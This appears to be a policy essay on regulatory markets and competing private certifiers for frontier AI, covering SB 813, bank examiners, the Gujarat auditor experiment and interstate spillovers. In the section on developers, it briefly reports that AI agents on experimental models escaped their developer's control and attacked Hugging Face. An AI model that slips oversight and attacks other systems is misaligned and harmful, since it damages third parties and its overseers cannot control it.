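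Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't always work or be appropriate, and they expect governments to keep private regulators honest and competing. There may also be too few regulators to compete. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of the proposal, raises the question of whether people would leave AI companies to start private regulators. It also assumes the government is strong enough to make every company that deploys advanced AI work with a private regulator.

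### Certification in exchange for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of his main inspirations, but he would make the system voluntary. He wrote the framework as a fellow at Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit that has since promoted the idea in several states. He also worked as a White House AI adviser before returning to Fathom, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

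A legislature would create a commission of officials and outside experts to license private certifiers. Certifiers would need technical and legal expertise and independence from the industry. Each would publish its own standards for safety and security. A developer could choose any certifier or none. If it chose one, the certifier would audit it every year. While the developer met the certifier's standards, victims couldn't win damages from it for harm users caused by misusing its models. The certifier could withdraw this protection if the developer broke the standards. The commission would audit the certifiers and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations.

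The protection has limits. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the model escaped from the developer's own computers and committed the fraud itself, the victims could sue the developer as they can now. Civil rights, consumer protection and environmental statutes would still apply. Ball also suggests weaker versions. The full protection could cover only incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. Or the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and let victims present evidence that it hadn't.

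Ball offers this protection because he thinks lawsuits are a bad way to regulate misuse. A phone company doesn't pay when someone commits fraud by phone, and he expects AI to have at least as many uses as the telephone. Without a law like his, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write its first safety standards, one case at a time. He doesn't want a single government agency to write them either, because lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose professions AI threatens would lobby the agency to hold the technology back, and Congress might underfund it.

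His main safeguard against a race to the bottom is that all of a certifier's clients lose their protection if the certifier loses its licence. The commission can revoke the licence if a lenient certifier approves a company whose models then cause a major harm. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

But the threat of losing legal protection may be too weak to deter developers from choosing a lenient certifier. Suppose a lenient certifier would save a developer $10 million a year, and losing its legal protection would cost it $100 million. The developer should avoid the lenient certifier only if the chance of revocation is above 10% a year. The chance could easily be lower, because major harms are rare and Ball, who calls the safeguard a "blunt instrument", wants the commission to revoke licences only for serious misconduct. The commission might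 also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence if most large developers used it, since they would all lose protection at once.

Under Ball's plan, certifiers could compete on strictness as well as method. Ball expects them to hold developers to a heightened standard of care, but each would decide what that means, at least until lawmakers had enough data to set targets. The commission would have no broad power to make rules, which Ball thinks would protect it from political interference. His plan is therefore closer to charter competition than Hadfield and Clark's. A certifier that depended on its clients' fees would also have a motive much like Delaware's, though Ball suggests limits on how many of its staff can come from the industry and on their ownership of AI shares.

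The plan lacks the nationwide reach of a corporate charter. If Ohio protected certified developers from lawsuits, a victim in Michigan could still sue under Michigan law. Ball prefers a federal law for this reason.

Ball admits the system could fail through corruption, excessive caution, inertia or needless complexity. He thinks avoiding these depends more on the culture of government than on clever rules. That is probably true of any regulator, but a competitive system was supposed to be attractive mainly because it relies less on the virtue of the people running it.

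### What competition could add

The case for private regulators is strongest where the government doesn't yet know what good regulation looks like. A private body could change a safety test in weeks, without waiting for a legislature. It could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and use AI to monitor its clients. If several such bodies tried different methods, everyone could learn by comparing the results, which isn't possible with a single regulator.

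Markets do offer speed, but a government that wants to can also write precise requirements quickly. Hadfield and Clark describe how China issued rules for generative AI in 2023 and turned them into detailed tests by 2024. For example, a developer there must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Hadfield and Clark also point out that nobody knows how these tests affect the quality or cost of AI systems, and that a one-party state can intervene in companies more directly.

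Ball weakens the argument from expertise by acknowledging in a footnote that the British and American AI safety institutes, both government bodies, had by most accounts hired capable staff. He relies more on the claim that agencies are slow to adopt new technology.

The chance to learn by comparing regulators is the best of the three arguments, but research on Delaware shows how difficult such comparisons could be. Daines found that Delaware companies were worth more, and critics replied that better companies might have chosen Delaware. Similarly, careful developers might choose the strictest certifier, whose clients would have fewer accidents even if its audits achieved nothing. Researchers could do little to adjust for this with only a handful of frontier developers. Having several certifiers test the same models would help, because differences in their findings would come from their methods.

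### What became of California's SB 813

California considered a plan like Ball's in 2025, when State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which Fathom sponsored. The bill would have let private bodies certify AI models and applications, and it would have protected companies more than Ball's plan. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have shielded everyone involved from lawsuits, including companies that used the certified system, unless the harm was intentional. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the developer.

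The state's attorney general would have approved the certifiers for three years, and could have revoked approval earlier if, for instance, a certified model caused significant harm. But the attorney general couldn't have changed a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. The committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would have an incentive to lower their standards. There might have been little competition, though, because Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified.

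Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the legal protection. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company could already tell a court that it had followed good standards, so it needed immunity only if the standards were bad. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet also opposed the bill, partly because they thought it gave industry too little say.

The bill stalled in 2025, and over the next year legislators removed most of what had made it unusual. The successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators considered having a new state commission approve private bodies before settling on an existing agency. Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026.

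| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the private bodies | What their approval or audit does in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Defeats claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| After amendments agreed in April 2025 | Attorney general | Creates a presumption that the developer took due care, which victims can rebut |
| Signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

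The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls the private bodies independent verification organisations. They may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency can suspend or remove an organisation for reasons including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. Developers don't have to hire one. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

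California ended up with a form of voluntary accreditation. A developer can choose who assesses it, as a company can choose its charter state, but its choice doesn't exempt it from any other law. It gains a credential to show customers and some evidence to use in court. The law gives limited support to the argument about speed. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for verification organisations, almost three years after the Senate committee considered the first version. Private regulators may be quick once they exist, but a government has to create the market for them first. The software trade group BSA called even this premature, since California doesn't generally require private companies to have their AI audited.

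### Verification bodies elsewhere

Other states have also moved cautiously. In April 2026 Virginia's governor signed a law that requires a legislative commission to study verification organisations, according to Fathom (2026). Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot with up to five such organisations the following month, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). An Ohio proposal, HB 628, comes closer to Ball's plan. Citizen Portal describes committee testimony about a draft provision that would give developers a presumption in their favour in court if they had completed verification. The witness expected schools and healthcare providers to be among the first to prefer verified products.

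Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that verification wouldn't be "a patchwork solution" because it could spread nationally without a federal law. TechNet disagrees, warning in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) that developers could face incompatible "best practices" in California, Ohio and Connecticut. Corporate charters avoid this problem because every state recognises the others' charters. Verification would need a similar agreement among states, or a federal law.

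Illinois instead made audits compulsory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, give it all the material it reasonably needs, and publish a summary of the findings. Developers can still choose their auditor, but they can't shop for weaker rules because the auditor mainly checks whether they are following the Illinois law.

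OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill even though it would not protect them from lawsuits, as Ball's plan would. This suggests that governments may not need to offer immunity to get leading developers to accept outside scrutiny. But a developer may support an audit that its competitors also have to undergo and still refuse to volunteer for one alone.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill that combines several of these ideas. A federal centre would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year to check their compliance and the adequacy of their safety frameworks. The centre could suspend or revoke the licence of an organisation that broke the rules, and refer problems at developers to the attorney general. As in Hadfield and Clark's plan, developers couldn't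 opt out, but each would hire the organisation that checked it.

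## Who chooses the regulator and what they can observe

Most proposals for private AI regulators let the developer choose its own regulator. Managers also choose where a company incorporates, despite their conflict of interest, but shareholders can vote against a move and investors can pay less for the shares. Competition between AI safety regimes would have a similar check if someone other than the developer wanted safe models, could tell whether a regime produced them, and could refuse a bad regime, but nobody clearly meets all three conditions.

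| Who | What they want | What they can observe | Whether they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Profit, speed and no disaster of its own | More than anyone else, but not everything | Yes, because it makes the choice |
| Investors | A high return | Published reports, and sometimes more for large investors | They can decline to invest |
| Business customers | A useful and reliable product | How the model behaves in their own work | They can buy from someone else |
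| Insurers | Premiums that exceed claims | Whatever they can demand before offering cover | They can refuse cover, but the developer may not need it |
| The public | To avoid harm | Published summaries and known accidents | Only through government |

Developers know the most about their models, but they can still miss a great deal. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California sued over the attack in November. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later. If a developer can miss this, its investors and customers are unlikely to notice it on their own.

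Investors are the closest match to shareholders in corporate law, since they can refuse to buy. They care about safety to the extent that an accident would cost the developer money, which may be much less than the harm to everyone else. They would also find it harder to judge a certifier's strictness than a state's corporate law. Investors can read Delaware's statutes and precedents, and economists still disagree about whether share prices reflect them. A certifier's strictness would depend on how well it tests models that outsiders have never seen.

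The public has the strongest interest in preventing a catastrophe, but people who never use a model can't protect themselves by switching to another. They can vote for legislators who set strict rules. If those legislators let developers choose among regulators, the public has no further say in which regulator a developer chooses.

### Reputation, customers and insurance

Supporters of private governance can reply that a developer with a bad safety record would lose customers, pay more for insurance and struggle to hire. This is a good argument for problems that happen often. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models to summarise patients' records, and one gets 1% of summaries wrong while the other gets 3% wrong. If the hospital checks a thousand summaries from each, it can expect to find about 10 wrong ones from the first model and 30 from the second, and can then buy the better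 model.

The risk of rare disasters is much harder to judge this way. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a major accident each year and a careless one has a 3% chance. A customer who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either then sees it go ten years without an accident. A careful developer would have such a record about 90% of the time and a careless one about 74% of the time, so the customer's estimate of the chance that the developer is careful should rise only from 50% to about 55%.

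Smaller accidents and independent tests can reveal more, so reputation should work better where the law makes developers report incidents. Ball also notes that antitrust law may discourage developers from sharing safety information directly with each other. A certifier or government body that worked with several developers could collect this information and notice patterns that no single developer would see.

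Large customers could demand this information before they buy. Governments have an additional reason to do so, because they are supposed to protect the public as well as their own computers. But *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that California's agencies gained access to ChatGPT with no fee per user and at half the usual price for usage, only weeks after the state sued OpenAI. California's attorney general is independently elected, so the two decisions don't necessarily reflect one policy. Still, a serious accident and a lawsuit evidently didn't stop California from making a deal.

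Insurers have more experience of judging risk, and they can require an inspection before they offer cover. But they can reward safety only if they can measure it. A developer with a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion claim would need to pay a premium of at least $100 million, while one with a 0.1% chance might pay only $10 million. An insurer with no past catastrophes to study can't easily tell which developer is which, and if it charges both the same, the safer one gains nothing from its lower risk.

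Insurers can also refuse to cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. But a developer that can't buy insurance can usually release its model anyway, so insurance is a much weaker check than a shareholder vote. A legislature could give insurers a veto by requiring developers to carry insurance.

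### Two sets of bank examiners

Banking offers better evidence about what happens when companies can choose their regulator. An American bank can choose a national or state charter, and the charter determines who supervises it. Simply comparing banks under different regulators would have the same problem as the studies of Delaware companies, because riskier banks might choose more lenient regulators.

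*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares federal and state examiners who inspect the same banks. Under a policy introduced in the 1990s, they take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each inspection ends with a rating from 1, for a sound bank, to 5, for one in severe trouble. The bank can't choose who comes next, so any consistent difference in the results must come from the examiners or from how banks respond to them.

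Federal and state examiners applied the same rules, but from 1996 to 2010 federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades of bank ratings, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The difference was largest in the rating of a bank's management, which relied most on examiners' judgment. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital to absorb losses, but Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that they lent less.

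The lenient ratings may have delayed fixes that banks needed. Banks failed more often in states with a wider gap between federal and state ratings. For an individual bank, a gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher chance of later falling into severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues caution that these correlations don't prove causation. They also note that the best rate of distress isn't zero, because banks have to take some risks to serve borrowers.

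Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where the examiners lacked money and staff. They found no evidence that examiners were trying to win jobs at the banks, and their study does not show that competition for charters caused the leniency. A state with high unemployment or an underfunded, understaffed regulator might also be lenient with a local AI developer, even if the state earned nothing from the developer's choice of regulator.

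The most worrying result for AI is that two regulators can enforce identical rules so differently. A developer could gain a great deal by choosing a lenient certifier, even if every certifier published the same standards. The developer would probably learn which certifier was lenient long before the public did, because it would deal with the certifier's staff and could talk to other clients.

A strict regulator also can't always make up for a lenient one. Federal and state examiners often oversaw a bank at the same time before they began taking turns. Once they did, the banks' ratings improved and their capital fell slightly, compared with similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. The banks also reported fewer bad loans. A government that supplemented a lenient private regulator with its own occasional inspections might therefore get less protection than it expected.

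### Countrywide's new regulator

In November 2006 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, confirmed that it would change regulators by giving up its national bank charter and becoming a thrift, a kind of savings bank that specialises in home loans. According to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006), this would move $88.9 billion of assets to the new charter. It would also replace two regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, with one, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Countrywide said publicly that it wanted a single regulator that understood housing.

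Countrywide gave other reasons internally. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 financial crisis for the US government, found a briefing paper that described OTS as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve and generally considered "a less sophisticated regulator". Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, wrote to colleagues that pay-option mortgages troubled the Federal Reserve but not OTS. These loans let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow, and they produced a large part of Countrywide's profits.

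OTS had its own reasons to welcome Countrywide. Patricia McCoy, a law professor, told the Senate Banking Committee in 2009 that the agency depended almost entirely on fees from the companies it regulated. OTS had also lost business earlier in 2006, when Citigroup decided to move $174 billion of assets out of its thrifts. The agency was promoting its charter through an outreach effort, and Countrywide's new charter took effect on 12 March 2007, as National Mortgage News reported.

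This is much clearer evidence of a company's motives than anything in the data on corporate charters. It is weaker evidence that the switch did harm, because Countrywide had already made many of its worst loans and Bank of America agreed to buy the failing company only ten months after the new charter took effect. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that letting firms choose their regulators had become "a race to the weakest supervisor", but it also found that regulators had ample power to prevent the crisis and didn't use it.

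David Zaring and Dain Donelson tested the wider claim about OTS. Zaring reports in *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) that publicly traded thrifts did at most marginally worse than banks in 2008. The returns of companies that had switched into or out of the thrift charter did not differ significantly from those of their peers. But the samples of switchers were small, and stock returns don't measure what borrowers lost. Citigroup's move also shows that not all large companies chose OTS.

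### Auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when polluting plants no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported it to the regulator. To prevent conflicts of interest, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for a false report, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

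These safeguards achieved little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost. Independent technicians measured pollution at a sample of plants under the ordinary system and found that 29% of the auditors' reports had falsely shown a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

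Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly divide 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the ordinary system. In the other, the regulator randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

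Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

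Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors, checked their work and changed their pay all at once, so they can't say how much each change contributed to the improvement. The result is still a serious warning for plans in which developers hire their own certifiers. California's SB 813 bars payments that depend on an assessment's result, but a certifier could still expect to lose a client for being too strict. The threat of losing a licence, which Ball relies on, also existed in Gujarat.

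A government could copy much of the Gujarat system for AI. It could assign auditors to developers, pay the auditors from a levy on the industry and have a second team repeat some of their tests. This would work best for things a second team can measure, such as whether a model will help a user make a weapon, but no team can repeat a measurement of the chance that a model will escape its developer's control next year.

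### Paying regulators to look

Even an independent regulator needs a reason to invest in good tests. In *Both eyes open*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han model how a government might provide one. In their model, companies race to develop a new AI capability and can go faster by neglecting safety. Private regulators decide whether to pay for good testing, and companies see their regulator's decision before choosing how safe to be. Only a regulator that has paid for good testing can catch an unsafe company. It does so some of the time, and slows the company down when it does.

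The model has 50 companies and 50 regulators. They tend to copy whoever is doing best and occasionally try something else. In the main example, unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but have a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Good testing catches 60% of unsafe companies and costs the regulator 1 unit of profit.

In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to keep companies safe. Once a regulator invests, companies see that they might be caught and start behaving safely. The regulator then has no unsafe companies to catch, so it earns no bounties to recover its investment. It stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

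Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend always paying regulators, then taking the money back if they miss an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit when the payment is 1.2 units and companies are safe only if their regulator invests.

| How the government pays | Regulator invests | Regulator doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| A bounty for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 |
| A regular payment, withdrawn after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

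Under the regular payment, investing earns the regulator 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. In general, investing is worthwhile only if the payment exceeds *c* / (1 − *q*²), where *c* is the extra cost of good testing and *q* is the chance that a regulator without it catches an unsafe company. If *q* is zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If *q* is 50%, the payment must exceed 1.33, because a regulator that doesn't invest will sometimes keep the payment by luck.

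The payment works less well if companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. Good testing still misses many of them, so a regulator that invests often forfeits the payment. It loses 0.57 on average and would do better not to invest. A larger payment would solve this, but it would also encourage regulators to slow companies down when the risks are low.

The model assumes that the government can make every company use a regulator and can discover which unsafe companies the regulators missed. If the government discovers them only after a disaster, regulators may keep their payments for years without doing any useful testing.

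A more important omission is that companies in the model are matched with a regulator instead of choosing one. So the model shows how to motivate a regulator that already has clients, but not what happens when clients prefer a lenient one. If the government paid a regulator 1.2 units and a developer offered it 2 units of extra business for being lenient, the regulator's best choice could change. The Gujarat experiment dealt with this problem by taking the choice away from the plants.

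### AI companies' own charters

Delaware and California have already bargained with OpenAI over how it governs itself. OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended its Delaware nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, demanded changes, using their power to enforce charity law. OpenAI's promise to stay in California was part of the wider deal over the 2025 restructuring.

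Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the nonprofit would keep control of the company. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, and its safety committee can stop the release of a new product. The nonprofit also had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors didn't sit on the company's board.

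Two officials who answered to voters had therefore obtained safety conditions that investors hadn't demanded. It is harder to tell how much difference the conditions made. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year later, found that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on the company's board. The second of the two who didn't, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

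The committee's power to stop a release wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack involved experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops its technology, but this only helps if someone notices the problem and tells the committee.

The attorneys general had this influence only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Elon Musk's xAI started instead as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the same legal form. It incorporated there in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025. A company can generally drop the status with its shareholders' approval, without asking any public official. Even if it keeps the status, outsiders usually can't sue to enforce its public purpose, because the law gives that right to shareholders.

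## Who bears the harm when rules are weak

Romano's defence of charter competition assumes that corporate law affects only people who agreed to it. Founders selling shares have a reason to reject a law that costs their company $50 million, because investors will pay less for the shares. If the law let the company do $50 million of damage to its neighbours, investors would pay no less, and might pay more, because the company would save the cost of preventing the damage. Share prices, shareholder votes and takeovers therefore don't protect people who own no shares.

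Outsiders' losses are also harder to measure. Peter Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, notes that Cary and Winter both expected competition to make corporate law laxer, and disagreed only about whether laxer law was better. They could use evidence to argue the point because scholars largely agreed that the goal was to raise share value. Much of what environmental law protects has no market price, and neither does a lower chance of an AI catastrophe.

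### What voters can't reach

Lynn LoPucki argues in *Corporate Charter Competition* (2018) that charter competition also harms voters by taking control of corporate law away from them. If Ohio's voters wanted large companies to give workers a third of their board seats, the internal affairs doctrine would limit an Ohio law to companies with Ohio charters, and those companies could switch to another state's charter. Delaware's voters would have the same problem.

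In *Corporate Charter Competition*, his summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, LoPucki writes that ending the competition is nearly impossible politically, and that until it ends, nobody can impose meaningful regulation through corporate law. The competition can therefore produce only deregulation. Daniel Greenwood writes in *Markets and Democracy* that Americans outside Delaware have no formal part in making the law that governs most large American companies.

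The usual reply is that other laws protect outsiders. Ohio can't require a Delaware company to put workers on its board, but it can regulate the company's wages and pollution in Ohio, and Congress can regulate the board. Cheffins and colleagues found that federal rules had more than made up for the decline in shareholder protection under state law. That finding is hard to reconcile with LoPucki's claim that voters have lost control.

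LoPucki's argument is stronger where corporate law decides what outsiders can recover. Shareholders normally lose no more than they paid for their shares, even if the company owes its victims far more, and courts usually apply the chartering state's law to decide on exceptions. New York's rule making large shareholders liable for unpaid wages is one such exception, and many people think it discourages companies from chartering there. A state that made a frontier developer's shareholders pay for a disaster would probably lose charters too.

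### When competing states set good standards

Competition between states needn't produce bad environmental rules, even though pollution harms people who own no part of the factory. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab (1988), in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, modelled regions that compete for industry by setting a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. A looser limit attracts capital, which raises workers' productivity and wages, but residents have to live with the pollution.

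In simplified form, each resident can consume *c* = *f*(*k*, *e*) − *rk*, where *k* is capital per worker, *e* is pollution per worker, *f* is what a worker produces with them, and *r* is the return investors could earn elsewhere. A tax on capital drives away investment that would have produced more than *r*, so residents lose more in wages than they collect in tax. They do best with a net tax of zero, meaning that the tax only covers the cost of services to businesses, such as fire protection.

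The region then has to decide how much pollution to allow. Suppose one more tonne would raise wages by $40. The region should allow it if it would do $30 of harm to residents, but not if it would do $60. Residents receive the whole gain and suffer the whole harm, so the limit they choose is also the best one for the country.

The result assumes that capital moves freely and workers don't move at all. It also assumes that residents have the same tastes and skills and work in the region where they live, and that officials know how much harm a looser limit would cause and do what voters want. Oates and Schwab showed that the result can fail if residents differ or the region taxes capital. If the extra tonne of pollution also brought in $30 of tax, for example, the region would gain $70, so it would accept $60 of harm. This is a concern for AI too, since state governments want the tax revenue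 that developers bring.

In 1992 Richard Revesz, a law professor, used the model to challenge one of the main arguments for federal environmental law, that states competing for industry would weaken their standards and end up worse off. In Swire's illustration of that argument, two states each start with the right standard, seven on a ten-point scale. Each lowers its standard to attract the other's factories, until both reach four. Together they have the same number of factories as before, but the air is dirtier in both.

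Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, argues that states are selling firms the right to locate within their borders. Competition among sellers usually helps everyone, and Oates and Schwab's model suggests that it does here too. Other models produce standards that are too weak, but some produce standards that are too strict, so they don't justify a general federal minimum. A federal minimum also might not end the race. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, gives the example of a state that has to raise its pollution standard and then weakens its worker safety rules to keep its factories.

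But Revesz accepts that pollution crossing state lines is a good reason for federal rules, at least where states can't easily bargain with one another. Such pollution violates the assumption that residents suffer all the harm. If $50 of the $60 of harm falls on people in the next state, the first state compares a $40 gain with a $10 loss and allows the pollution.

Even without competition, a state whose factories could never move would have too little reason to protect its neighbours. So evidence that companies rarely leave a regime, or that states barely compete, is no reason to worry less about spillovers.

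A national rule can fail if it measures the wrong thing. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited how dirty the air could be in each place, which gave states a reason to encourage tall chimneys that sent the smoke elsewhere. Revesz reports that the United States had two chimneys over 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

### Rivers that cross state lines

States seem to pass some pollution on to their neighbours. Under the Clean Water Act, the federal government sets pollution standards but can let a state issue and enforce the permits, and states gained this power at different times. Hilary Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, used these differences in timing to study water quality at 501 monitoring stations from 1973 to 1995. She could compare water at the same station before and after the state upstream took over its permits, which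 avoids attributing pollution from cities or farms near a state border to the border itself.

Sigman scored water quality with an index of five common pollutants. The score was 4% lower downstream of a state that controlled its own permits, a drop of about 2.3 points from an average of 58.7. Water quality within a state did not change significantly when that state gained control. This is what we would expect if states were less careful about pollution that flowed across their borders than about pollution that stayed within them. Sigman put the environmental damage downstream at $17 million in 1983.

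The effect is modest and depends somewhat on how it is measured. It fell to 2% and lost statistical significance when Sigman used pollution levels for the whole year instead of the summer. Rivers that formed the border between two states were 6% dirtier if at least one of the states controlled its own permits, but that result also weakened under a different definition of which stations were near a border. But federal standards applied throughout, so the study measures only the harm that states could cause within those standards.

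Countries have no government above them to set such standards. Sigman's earlier work on rivers shared by countries, *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers*, suggests that the same behaviour may raise pollution substantially, though the estimates depend on how the analysis treats differences between countries. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, found that dams were more common in parts of river basins some distance upstream of a foreign country. They also found some evidence that water treaties and international lenders reduced the problem.

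### A state with 12% of the harm

The same reasoning applies to a state that regulates a frontier developer. Suppose an AI accident would hurt people across the country, with 12% of the harm falling on the developer's home state. That is roughly California's share of the American population. Suppose also that the state's residents bear the whole cost of any safeguard, through lower profits, wages and tax revenue. The figures below are invented, and each row shows the effect of adding one more safeguard.

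| Safeguard | Yearly cost | National harm avoided | Home state's share of that harm | Best for the country? | Best for the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tests before release | $5m | $100m | $12m | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | $20m | $120m | $14.4m | Yes | No |
| Close monitoring of internal use | $40m | $90m | $10.8m | Yes | No |
| Six-month delay before every release | $150m | $80m | $9.6m | No | No |

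The state requires only the basic tests. The audit and the monitoring would cost $60 million and prevent $210 million of harm, so the country loses $150 million a year. This state will reject any safeguard that costs more than 12 cents per dollar of harm it prevents, even if its legislators are honest, well informed and entirely loyal to their voters.

The result in this example depends on who pays. If the developer passed the cost on to customers around the country, and 12% of them lived in the state, the state would bear the same share of the cost as of the harm and would make the right choice. If its share of the cost were smaller than its share of the harm, it might demand too much safety at other people's expense. California may therefore be more willing to regulate companies that sell nationwide than this example implies, though it has more to lose than other states when the costs fall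 on its developers.

Tennessee can't issue permits to a North Carolina factory that pollutes a river flowing into Tennessee, but New York can use a market-access rule to regulate a Californian AI developer that sells to New Yorkers. Several states can therefore protect their own residents from the same developer. But each state still counts only the harm to its own residents. If one state's rules make a model safer everywhere, the others may leave that state to fight the developer and pay the regulators.

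### A developer that can't pay for the damage

Lawsuits can partly correct a state's neglect of outsiders. A California developer that injures people in Michigan may have to compensate them, even if California's legislators never considered them. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to prevent that harm.

However, a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage. A precaution costing $300 million a year that halved this chance would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year, so it would be worth taking. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so the precaution would save it an average of only $100 million a year, and it would do better financially to take the risk.

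If the developer has assets *A* and an accident could cause damage *H*, the developer has a financial reason to take a precaution only if it costs less than the reduction in the accident's probability multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *H*. In this example, the developer ignores four-fifths of the harm. A developer that is nearly out of money has even less to lose. Raising the damages that courts can award won't help, because the developer already can't pay for all the harm.

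The problem should be smaller for the largest technology companies, which are worth far more than $100 billion. But a large company can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. As a shareholder, the parent then usually owes the victims nothing beyond what it has invested in the subsidiary.

When an accident could cause more harm than a developer can pay for, a government can require precautions or make the developer carry insurance. Insurance pays only up to the policy's limit, and a developer might not find anyone willing to insure it for $100 billion. Requiring precautions doesn't depend on the developer's wealth, but a state has too little reason to require them if most of the harm would fall outside its borders. Both protections can therefore fail when the harm is widespread and exceeds the developer's assets.

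### How far AI harms reach

The damage that competition between AI safety regimes can do depends partly on who is harmed. Some harms fall on people who chose the product, and others on people who have never heard of the developer.

| Who suffers | Example | What protects them | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | The user can switch products, sue or vote for stricter rules | Users can't easily judge rare risks |
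| Someone else in the state | A user defrauds a neighbour with a cloned voice | The victim can sue and vote in the state where the user acted | The victim had no say in which model the user chose |
| People across a border | A user in one state shuts down a hospital's computers in another | The hospital can sue, and its own state may regulate the developer | The state where the developer works has too little reason to prevent it |
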